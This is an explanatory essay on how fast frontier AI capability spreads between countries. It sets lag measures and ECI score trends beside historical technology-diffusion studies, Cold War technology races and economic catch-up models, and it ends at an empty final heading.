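# How fast frontier AI capability spreads between countries, and how to forecast the lag

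## What a capability lag between countries is

A capability lag between countries is the number of months or years between when one country's laboratories reach a level of AI capability and when another country's do. For example, the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, then the world's strongest language model, in March 2023. A Chinese model first scored higher 14 months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining models' results on many tests into one score.

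Such a score is based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for marking the answers, so researchers can compare models released years apart. The ECI has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, a score of 150. The original GPT-4 scores about 126.

### Building, access and use

Three things spread between countries at very different speeds: the ability to build a frontier model, access to a model built elsewhere, and the use of AI across an economy. The 14-month lag for GPT-4 was a lag in building, so it is weak evidence about how soon firms in China or elsewhere start using such models.

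Building a model takes skilled people, data and a great deal of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses three imaginary investors, one large, one moderate and one a private individual, to illustrate why a capability reaches different developers at different times. At first, none of them can afford the compute for some capability X. Better methods then reduce the compute X requires, so the large investor gets it first, the moderate one later and the individual last. The paper calls this the access effect. The same methods also raise what the large investor's compute can achieve, which the paper calls the performance effect, so by the time the individual has X, the large investor has something a good deal stronger.

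A follower can save itself some of this work by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained a mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba, also a Chinese company, on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. A government can try to slow followers with a chip export control, a rule that bans the sale of advanced AI chips to certain countries or requires the seller to get a licence.

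People in other countries can gain access to a model on the day it is released. If the model is closed, they can use it only through the developer's service, and the developer keeps its weights private. These are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) points out that a country without the capacity or the will to build its own AI can import it, because its firms can use a foreign company's closed model in a web browser. Such access lasts only as long as the provider and the governments on both sides permit it, whereas nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded. Price also affects how widely a model is used. DeepSeek gave away its model under a permissive licence and offered a free chatbot, and Microsoft's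 *Global AI adoption in 2025* found DeepSeek most widely used in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, with growing popularity across Africa.

Use across an economy tends to be the slowest of all. Economists who study general-purpose technologies (those that most of the economy uses, that keep improving and that prompt further inventions, such as steam power, electricity or computing) distinguish between the adoption lag and the intensity of use. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, and the intensity of use is how much the country uses it after that. Heavy use can come years after first use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research settings often need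 another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

Countries that build the leading AI models don't necessarily use AI the most. The United States has built the world's leading models, yet Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* ranks it 21st in the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The American share was 31.3 percent, compared with 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first. *微软报告* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's next report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the American share at 33.0 percent in the second quarter, with no change in rank. Microsoft estimates these shares from data its own products send back, adjusted for differences in market share and internet access, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but not uncertain enough to explain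 the gap between first place in building and 21st in use. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. The essay argues that judgements of technological leadership should give diffusion capacity more weight than they usually do.

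### Stating the distance in months or in points

The frontier is the highest measured capability among the AI models released by a given date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, defines it almost the same way, as the model with the highest ECI that is publicly or commercially available on that date. Because only released models count, the measured lag is shorter than the lag between laboratories if a laboratory in the leading country withholds its best model for half a year while its foreign rivals release theirs immediately.

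The leader is the country whose models set the frontier, which since 2023 has been the United States. A follower is any country whose best model is below that frontier. The gap between leader and follower can be measured in three ways, and writers often use one where readers expect another.

- **Backward lag:** on a given day, the time since the leader's best model was no better than the follower's best model is now.
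- **Time to match:** the time from the release of one named leading model to the first follower model that equals it.
- **Level gap:** the difference in score between the leader's and the follower's best models on the same day.

A hypothetical example shows how these measures differ. Suppose the leader releases model A in January and a better model, B, in July, and the follower releases its first model as good as A the next January. The time to match A is 12 months. On the day the follower matches A, the backward lag is only six months, because the leader had nothing better than A until July, and the level gap is B's score minus A's. One day earlier, the backward lag was almost 12 months, because the follower still fell short of A. The 14 months for GPT-4 is a time to match, and it is also the peak that the backward lag reached just before the Chinese model came out.

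An analyst can calculate the backward lag for any day on which both countries have a scored model, so it is suitable for following a trend. The time to match is easier to understand, but it can be calculated only after a follower has matched the leading model. Until then, the analyst knows only that it is at least as long as the wait so far. An average over completed matches is therefore biased towards short times.

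*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of treaties to pause AI development, calls the backward lag the "calendar lag" and the level gap the "capability gap". It adds the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop all work and still be ahead. The catch-up time is hypothetical and can differ a good deal from the backward lag.

### How the lag can hold steady while the gap grows

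On a chart of score against date, a follower that is always six months behind the leader has the same rising line, shifted six months to the right. While the leader's line is straight, the vertical distance between the two lines is constant. If the leader's line becomes steeper, that distance grows, even though the follower is still six months behind.

Epoch AI's figures can supply the slopes. Since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, Epoch AI found, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Let an imaginary leader start at 120 points, climb at the slower rate for 12 months and then switch to the faster one:

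| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Backward lag | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 126 | 123 | 6 months | 3 points |
| 15 | 129.5 | 124.5 | 6 months | 5 points |
| 18 | 133 | 126 | 6 months | 7 points |
| 24 | 140 | 133 | 6 months | 7 points |

The capability gap more than doubles between months 12 and 18, then holds at 7 points because the follower is by then improving at the faster rate too. While both countries improve at the same constant rate, the gap equals the lag multiplied by that rate. If the leader kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening even if the lag stayed the same.

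A simple equation produces the same pattern. To describe a country that imports its AI, *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* assumes that the effectiveness of AI there, A, moves towards the world frontier, Ã, according to

dA/dt = ρ · T · (Ã − A).

Here ρ is the speed of diffusion, and T stands for openness to trade, foreign investment or absorptive capacity, which is a country's ability to understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere, through its skills, firms and institutions. The country closes the remaining distance at a rate of ρT per year. If the frontier rises steadily by v points a year, the country ends up v/(ρT) points and 1/(ρT) years behind it. The delay in years therefore doesn't depend on v. With ρT equal to 2, the delay is half a year, and the distance is 3 points when v is 6 and 7 points when v is 14, as in the table.

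The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI, so a lag of a given number of months now covers a greater difference in what models can do. Epoch AI reports the gap between open-weight and closed models in both months and ECI points. From January 2026 into that spring, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind, and 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. The same gap can seem close to parity when expressed in months and much larger when expressed as the difference between two GPT versions.

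### Why the length of the lag matters

The lag gives defenders time to prepare for misuse. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Once a frontier model can do something dangerous, defenders know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and they have until the capability is widely available to get ready. They might help power grid operators rework their security, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for such work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, because it reduces the expected harm from a capability, however widely it has spread. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances fast enough.

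An open-weight release usually ends the buffer, because a developer can monitor and ban the users of a closed model but cannot control copies on other people's machines. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models of 2026, both Chinese, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The institute warned that these lags do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between countries, but Epoch AI found the two closely alike, since nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights and the frontier American ones were closed.

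The compute needed for any fixed level of capability keeps falling. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Export controls on chips are therefore unlikely to keep a fixed capability from a terrorist group permanently. They are better suited to limiting who can build the clusters of perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier training requires. Against a rival state, then, the natural measure of a control's success is the number of months it adds to the lag. That number can only be estimated, because nobody can observe the lag that would have existed without the control. Measuring the gap in points can also mislead. If a government had imposed a chip control in month 12 of the table above, an observer who looked only at points would have seen the gap more than double within six months and might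 have credited the policy, even though the follower was no further behind in time than before.

Agreements between states depend on the lag because each side needs time to react if the other cheats. In Gan's model, the leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause. If the follower secretly resumes, it catches up in 12 months, twice the original lag. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by absorbing the leader's advances, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. As the gap shrinks, there is less to absorb, so the follower has to rely more on its own slow research. If its research speed is constant, it closes an initial gap of G months in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

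The 12-month catch-up time shrinks as the pause continues. Gan assumes that both countries keep accumulating chips, with computing power doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of honest compliance and 5.7 months after two, even though the level gap is unchanged. An inspectorate that needs ten months to discover cheating would therefore be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. The follower's resources matter as much as its starting position. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

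Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a published scenario, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for the United States or China. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause does lasting damage, but in the model's main simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause is overtaken, restarts, and still reaches the final level of capability first.

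## How long earlier technologies took to spread between countries

Steamships, electricity, computers and other major inventions took years or decades to reach most of the world. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies. They estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

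Most research of this kind uses the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, which covers 104 technologies in 161 countries (Comin and Hobijn, 2009, *The CHAT Dataset*). Its figures are mostly annual, reaching back to the early nineteenth century for the oldest technologies and ending in 2003. Each series measures how much of a technology a country used each year, for example by counting machines (tractors), output (tonnes of steel from one type of furnace) or users (households with cable television). Many series begin long after the technology arrived, so economists have to infer the date of arrival.

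### Inferring the date of arrival from a curve

Comin and Hobijn (2008) set out the method in full in the working version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. They treat a technology as a stream of improved versions, so "steamships" covers the first design and every better one that followed. A new version adds a lot to what the technology can do when a country has only a few versions, but little once it has many. Use therefore grows very fast just after the technology arrives and more slowly later, so a curve of use on a logarithmic scale climbs steeply before it flattens. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived there recently.

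In the equation that they fit, m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, y is the logarithm of GDP, y − l is the logarithm of GDP per person, and T is the unknown year of arrival:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)]

The income terms account for richer countries buying more of everything and paying higher wages. β₁ is the country's own general level of use, and β₂ is a steady trend that all countries share. The values of μ and α are set in advance at 1.3 and 0.3. Apart from the income terms, only ln(t − T) curves over time. Its slope is 1/(t − T), which falls from 0.2 five years after arrival to 0.02 fifty years after.

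Comin and Hobijn first fit the equation to the United States, whose data they consider the most reliable, to estimate β₂ and β₃. They then hold those two values fixed and find the β₁ and T that best fit each other country's data. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

For steam and motor ships, 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent, is counted as the year of invention. The estimated arrival dates are 1813 in the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1868 in Argentina (80 years), 1901 in Japan (113 years) and 1959 in Nigeria (171 years). The American curve is already quite flat in the early data, while Argentina's is steeper and Japan's is steeper still. Japan had a higher level of use than Argentina, but that affects β₁, not the estimated arrival date.

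Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, interpret such a lag as the average delay with which successive versions of a technology reach a country. The 1901 estimate therefore isn't the date of Japan's first steamship, and Japanese companies were running steamships decades earlier. The equation also fits Japan badly, because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet. It explains only 14 percent of the variation in Japan's series, compared with 96 percent for Argentina.

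Of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data, 836 gave a plausible and precise arrival date. For most of the others, the estimated date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. Usable estimates for older, slower-spreading technologies are scarcer in poor countries, so Comin and Hobijn suspect that their average lags for those countries are too short.

### Lags for particular technologies

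Two later studies repeated the analysis with more technologies. Comin and Mestieri's covers 25. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31, including mobile networks and renewable energy. The table gives the average lag in years from each study. The 2008 figures come from the working version, which has an overall average of 47 years. The published version's average is 45, so its lags for individual technologies may also differ slightly.

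| Technology | Year of invention | 2008 estimate | 2014 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 121 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 83 | 74 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 50 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 48 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 39 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 | 28 | 28 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
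| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | – | – | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | – | 2 |

The close agreement between the columns is weaker confirmation than it looks, because all three studies take their data on the older technologies from CHAT and use nearly the same model.

Lags vary widely around the average. In the 2008 version, the median lag is 35 years, well below the mean, and the standard deviation is 39 years. Differences between technologies explain about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. The lag shrinks by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This slope is almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers or post-war globalisation. Comin and Hobijn point out that a linear trend cannot continue forever. Starting from the internet's lag of eight years,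 the same trend would reach zero for a technology invented in about 2002.

Fink and colleagues summarise the lag as falling from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which 3G took seven years and 4G took two, and these are the only technologies in their data invented after 2000. The lag has clearly shortened, but the 15-year figure isn't a reliable basis for a forecast.

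For the study's newer technologies, the measured lag also depends heavily on the starting date. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years and electric cars 37 years, both far longer than the lag for personal computers. The study counts solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973. Both products remained expensive for decades afterwards, so much of the measured lag is time that rich and poor countries alike spent waiting for prices to fall.

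### From lags since invention to lags between countries

The 45-year average runs from invention to adoption, and even the leading country took time to adopt each technology. The gap between two countries is therefore the difference between their lags, which can be calculated from the 2008 version because it lists how much sooner or later than average various countries adopted each technology. By this calculation, Japan adopted the telephone 16 years after the United States, cars 15 years after, electricity five, personal computers three and the internet two. It adopted mobile phones two years before the United States. The gap between rich industrial countries was thus often a few years, even when the world average lag was half a century.

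The usage lag, a backward lag in amount of use, is the number of years since the United States last used a technology as intensively as a given country does now. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *World Technology Usage Lags*, calculated such lags for ten technologies in 185 countries and found them large, often comparable to the lags in income per person.

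How quickly do such gaps close? Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, studied about 115 technologies and found that, within a typical one, countries' levels of use converged at an average rate of 4 percent a year. If 96 percent of a gap remains after one year, 0.96ⁿ remains after n years, and half remains when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.96 ≈ 17 years.

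A quarter of the gap between countries remains after 34 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones, so the half-life was about a third as long.

In the equation for a country that imports its AI, a rate of 4 percent a year would leave the country 25 years behind the frontier, and a lag of six months requires a rate fifty times as high. The historical rate at which whole economies came to use machines cannot plausibly be adjusted to show how fast AI laboratories catch up with each other.

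### Technologies arrived sooner, but the gap in use widened

Two countries' diffusion curves can have the same shape but different positions. One curve may lie further to the right because the technology arrived later, or lower because the country uses less of it relative to its income, even in the long run. Comin and Hobijn measured the rightward shift. Comin and Mestieri measured both shifts and found that they changed in opposite directions over two centuries.

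Adoption lags in Western and non-Western countries converged. The trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 39 years to reach a typical Western country (their Western group includes Japan) and 88 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For a technology invented in 1980, the lags are about 11 and 15 years.

Intensity of use diverged between Western and other countries. The same kind of trend line puts non-Western countries at about 68 percent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820, but only 29 percent for one invented in 1980. Income diverged too. Average income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) put the trends in arrival and intensity of use into a growth model, which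 reproduced three quarters of the increase. Late arrival explained a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lower intensity of use explained the divergence in the twentieth.

This divergence is consistent with the convergence of 4 percent a year because the two findings come from different comparisons. The 4 percent is the rate at which latecomers to a technology, who start from almost nothing, gain on its early users as it ages. The divergence appears when one compares older technologies with newer ones. For example, the gap that eventually remains for poor countries has been wider for cars than it was for railways.

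Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, extended many of the CHAT series to about 2020 and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They measured most technologies per person, without Comin and Mestieri's adjustment for income, and separated consumption technologies from those that firms use in production. Consumption technologies converged strongly. In 2020 the poorest fifth of countries had 64 percent as many mobile phone subscriptions per person as the richest fifth, up from zero in 1980. For passenger cars, the ratio rose from 3 percent in 1930 to 33 percent in 2020, although only 25 countries had data for both years.

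Production technologies converged more slowly, and some did not converge at all. Electricity consumption per person in the poorest fifth was 2.7 percent of that in the richest fifth in 1970 and 2.5 percent in 2010. Kenny and Yang class most electricity as a production technology because industry, farms and offices use most of it. They add that countries need not adopt every production technology, since consumers everywhere have gained from mobile phones that only a few countries make. Even so, electricity is a general-purpose technology, and the poorest countries made no relative progress in using it.

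In the WIPO study, which has the most recent figures, Fink and colleagues put average intensity in developing economies at 53 percent of the level in advanced ones. They too found divergence for technologies invented before 1990, with lower relative intensity in developing economies for more recent inventions. The trend reversed for technologies invented after 1990, and developing economies reached 135 percent of the advanced level for 4G.

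That reversal is weak evidence about use. The only technologies in the study invented after 1990 are the 2G, 3G and 4G networks, and the study measures each by the number of people who live within its coverage. Somebody who lives near a 4G mast but has no smartphone counts in full. The 2G results also rest on 23 countries, because the estimates for the other 87 with data failed the tests for plausibility and precision. For the newest technologies, the study found convergence in access, which is compatible with a wide and lasting gap in how much people use them.

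### How long rival states took to match each other

The record looks very different when a government sets out to reproduce a rival's strategic technology as fast as it can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, tabulates when various states first achieved nuclear weapons, space launches and other such technologies, as evidence on how long one AI project might stay ahead of all others. The exact dates of four of these races give the following gaps between the first state and the second:

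| Achievement | First state | Second state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a fission bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 20 February 1962 | 10 months |

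Two of these gaps depend heavily on how the achievement is defined. The hydrogen bomb gap shrinks from 37 months to nine if we count the Soviet device of August 1953, as some lists do, but that device had a single stage and drew most of its energy from fission. In human spaceflight, John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth ten months after Yuri Gagarin did. The gap is only 23 days if we count Alan Shepard's earlier suborbital flight.

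The third and later states took much longer. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, although British scientists had worked on the American project. France took more than 14 years and China more than 19. China put a person into orbit in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. The second state can therefore follow within months even when the third or fifth takes decades.

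The table also leaves out achievements that no second country has matched, so an average of the lags in it would miss them. American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Union tried to do the same but gave up, and 57 years later the United States is still the only country to have landed people there.

### Which record is the better guide to AI

In the CHAT studies, a technology arrives when people in a country start to use it, even if it was made elsewhere. Comin and Hobijn estimate, for example, that Singapore adopted the personal computer in 1987. These studies are therefore evidence about access to AI and its use, but they provide almost no evidence about how soon a second country can build a frontier model. The nuclear and space races are a better comparison for building, because a state had to produce the technology itself. A Chinese model took 14 months to match GPT-4,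 which is within the range of four to 49 months for those races, but the range is so wide that the match is only weak support for the comparison.

Even for access, extending the historical trend gives poor forecasts. The trend that Fink and colleagues fitted to all their technologies implies a typical lag of about eight years for something invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. Their separate trend for technologies invented after 1990 implies about a year and a half. They report that the American share of ChatGPT's traffic fell from more than 70 percent at launch to around 25 percent within a month, as people elsewhere took it up. A chatbot needs no new masts, roads or power stations where people already have the internet, whereas most of the technologies behind the trend needed new infrastructure. The evidence on intensity of use probably applies better to AI, because skills, complementary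 investment and the reorganisation of firms still limit heavy use of a production technology when it is delivered over the internet.

The choice of countries matters as much as the definition of arrival. Most of the countries in an average over 139 or 166 were never close to the frontier. Japan's lags of two to 16 years in the technologies above are more useful than the 45-year average for estimating how far China is behind the United States in AI, and the Soviet Union's 49 months is more useful still. But the races include only states that had the means and the will to compete, and mostly those that succeeded, so they don't show how soon a country without large computing clusters or a big research workforce could build a frontier model.

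Most of the CHAT technologies were also for sale. Makers of telephones and tractors wanted foreign customers, so the delay came mainly from the buyers' side. The United States kept the design of the atomic bomb secret, and from 1946 the law barred it from sharing the design even with Britain. Soviet spies obtained it anyway, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the American plutonium bomb of 1945. The 49-month lag therefore reflects both the delay from secrecy and the time saved by espionage, and one case is not enough to separate the two. The satellite race involved little copying. The United States had announced its own satellite programme in 1955, two years before the Soviet launch, so the four-month lag measures how close two parallel efforts were. A short lag in AI could likewise come from imitation or from independent work already under way, and an attempt by the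 leader to withhold its technology would affect the two very differently.

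## Why followers catch up, and why they stay behind

A follower can advance faster than the leader because copying is usually cheaper than inventing. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, so it slows down. Economists have built a theory of catch-up on these two observations, mainly to explain why productivity differs between whole economies. Its formulas for how far behind a follower settles apply to AI if each term has a sensible counterpart there.

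### Backwardness as an advantage

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron first set out the theory in 1951, in an essay on the industrialisation of nineteenth-century Europe. Marx had written that an industrial country shows a less developed one its future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth, because backwardness itself may lead a country to develop quite differently and at a different speed.

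Latecomers lacked much of what England had started with, such as capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs, so they found substitutes. Fishlow (2003) gives the main examples in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, a review of Gerschenkron's work. Large banks provided the capital in Germany, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state took on a larger and more direct role. The more backward the country, the more likely it was to depend on borrowed technology, build large plants and hold down consumption by force. Once growth began, it tended to come in a spurt. Fishlow mainly criticizes Gerschenkron for paying too little attention to the interests competing to control the state, and for not making the many countries that failed to develop central to his theory.

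*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) attributes followers' spurt in growth to their outdated equipment. Suppose a leader and a follower both replace 20-year-old machines with the best now available. The leader's old machines were the best available when it bought them, so it gains 20 years of progress. If the follower's were already 15 years out of date when new, it gains 35 years of progress from the same investment. This advantage shrinks as the follower modernises.

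Abramovitz tested the idea on 16 countries. If backwardness helps, the countries with the lowest productivity at the start should grow fastest, and the rank correlation between starting level and later growth should be close to −1. From 1870 to 1979 it was −0.97. The relationship was much less reliable over shorter periods. The correlation was +0.48 from 1938 to 1950, a period dominated by war, and −0.13 from 1973 to 1979. The long-run figure also overstates the support for the theory, because the sample included only countries that were rich by the end of the period, which excluded any that started poor and stayed poor.

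Abramovitz expected only some poor countries to catch up. The most promising are technologically backward but have a high "social capability", which includes education, experience of running large enterprises, financial institutions that can raise money for them, and openness to new firms. Abramovitz admitted that no one knows exactly what social capability means or how to measure it. This makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a follower that failed to catch up lacked social capability. Social capability can also grow as a country catches up, and if it does, the country need not slow down and may even overtake the leader.

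### How far behind a follower settles

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, had already put catch-up into an equation. They began with American farmers. The better educated ones adopted profitable techniques earlier, because they could judge from technical publications which were promising, while the others prudently waited to see how their neighbours fared. In the simplest version of the model, the lag is a fixed number of years that falls with education. Nelson and Phelps thought this unrealistic, since followers ought to move faster when they have more to gain, and proposed instead

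dA/dt = φ(T − A).

The earlier equation for a country that imports its AI has the same form. T is now the frontier's level of technology, A is the follower's, and φ is the rate of catch-up, which education raises.

Suppose that the frontier grows at a constant rate g, so that T is proportional to e^(gt). In the long run the follower grows at the same rate. If it grew faster, the distance would shrink and slow it down, and if it grew more slowly, the distance would widen and speed it up. A therefore settles at a constant fraction x of T. Substituting A = xT into the equation gives gx = φ(1 − x), so

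A/T = φ/(φ + g).

Nelson and Phelps stopped at the gap in levels, but the lag in years takes only one more step. If the follower is L years behind, A today equals T as it was L years ago, which is e^(−gL) times T today. Setting e^(−gL) equal to φ/(φ + g) gives

L = ln(1 + g/φ)/g.

Because ln(1 + z) is never greater than z, the lag never exceeds 1/φ.

If φ is 0.5 a year, the limit on the lag is two years. If the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, the follower settles at 96 percent of the leader's level and 1.96 years behind. If the frontier grows at a rate of 50 percent a year, the follower settles at half the leader's level and 1.39 years behind. Faster progress at the frontier thus leaves the follower much further behind in level but somewhat less far behind in time.

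The follower's technology is a weighted average of the frontier's past levels, whose average age is 1/φ. If the frontier grows linearly, this average equals the frontier's level 1/φ ago, so the lag is exactly 1/φ. If it grows exponentially, the most recent levels raise the average above that level, so the lag is shorter than 1/φ.

### Followers that fall away for good

In Nelson and Phelps's model, any follower with φ above zero eventually grows as fast as the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, showed that this reassuring result depends on the exact form of the equation. They let the follower innovate for itself at rate gᵢ while the leader grows at rate gₘ, and compared two ways in which copying might add to the follower's growth:

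exponential: (dA/dt)/A = gᵢ + c(T/A − 1)

logistic: (dA/dt)/A = gᵢ + c(1 − A/T)

The rate c corresponds to φ. The two forms behave almost identically when the follower is close to the leader, but very differently when it is far behind. In the exponential form, the contribution from copying grows without limit as the follower falls further behind, so at some distance it is always enough to keep pace. In the logistic form, that contribution can never exceed c. If gᵢ + c is less than gₘ, the follower cannot match the leader's growth even when it still has everything to copy, and A/T falls towards zero.

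In one example, a leader grows by 2 percent a year, a follower's own innovation adds 1 percent a year, and c is 0.5 percent. Under the exponential form, the follower settles at a third of the leader's level, about 55 years behind. The follower cannot grow by more than 1.5 percent a year under the logistic form, so in the long run its lag lengthens by three months every year.

Benhabib and Spiegel fitted an equation that includes both forms as special cases to productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. The results favoured the logistic form, but only at the 10 percent significance level, and when they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, the results did not clearly favour either form. Their preferred estimate implies that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell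 further behind the United States. This is weaker support than it seems, because they estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth it was used to predict. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the updated threshold.

Which form applies depends on the cost of copying. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1997) presents a model in which followers converge because copying is cheaper than innovation over some range, and slow down because copying becomes more expensive as they approach the leader. Let B be the number of products the follower can make as a fraction of the leader's. Benhabib and Spiegel write the cost of copying one more product as ηB^σ, where η and σ are positive constants. A follower far enough behind can then copy for almost nothing, so the gap cannot keep widening, as in the exponential form. If the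 cost is η/(1 − B) instead, it still rises near the frontier but never drops below η, and a country that cannot afford that minimum keeps falling further behind.

Copying is seldom close to free. Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues surveyed 48 product innovations in American chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery in 1981, and found that imitation cost on average 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took 70 percent as long. Those firms were close to the frontier, where copying should be expensive according to the theory. If copying were free everywhere, nobody would have much reason to pay for invention. Barro and Sala-i-Martin conclude that where intellectual property rights are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy.

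### The lag for a score that rises in points

These ratios aren't meaningful for ECI scores, because the scale has no natural zero. The theory has to be restated in terms of point differences, which are meaningful.

Suppose that the leader's score rises by s points a month. As in Gan's model of a pause, the follower gains a points a month from its own research and closes a share δ of the level gap. The gap G then changes according to

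dG/dt = s − a − δG.

It stops changing when G = (s − a)/δ. The leader takes G/s months to cover that many points, so the lag settles at

lag = (1 − a/s)/δ.

If the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's progress (a/s = 0.5) and it absorbs a twelfth of the gap each month, the lag is 0.5 × 12 = 6 months. At the recent frontier pace of 14 ECI points a year, the level gap is 7 points. Half of the follower's progress comes from its own research and half from absorption. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 8.3 months to catch up, by Gan's formula.

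Now suppose s doubles to 28 points a year while a stays the same. The ratio a/s falls to 0.25, so the lag settles at 0.75 × 12 = 9 months. The level gap triples to 21 points. If the follower's research had also doubled in speed, the lag would have stayed at six months and the gap would only have doubled.

The lag doesn't go straight from six months to nine:

| Months after the leader speeds up | Level gap (points) | Backward lag (months) |
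|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 15.8 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
| Long run | 21.0 | 9.0 |

For the first five months the lag gets shorter. The wider gap gives the follower more to absorb, so the follower speeds up, but the backward lag still compares it with scores the leader reached before accelerating. An observer who tracked only the lag would think the follower was catching up just as it began to lose ground.

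If a equals s, the follower eventually closes the whole gap. If a is greater than s, the follower overtakes the leader and the formula no longer applies, because there is nothing left to absorb. The formula also assumes that a follower 20 points behind absorbs twice as many points a month as one 10 points behind. If distant methods are harder to use, as in the logistic form, the lag after an acceleration would be longer than nine months and might never settle.

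### Whether modern technology is too complex to copy

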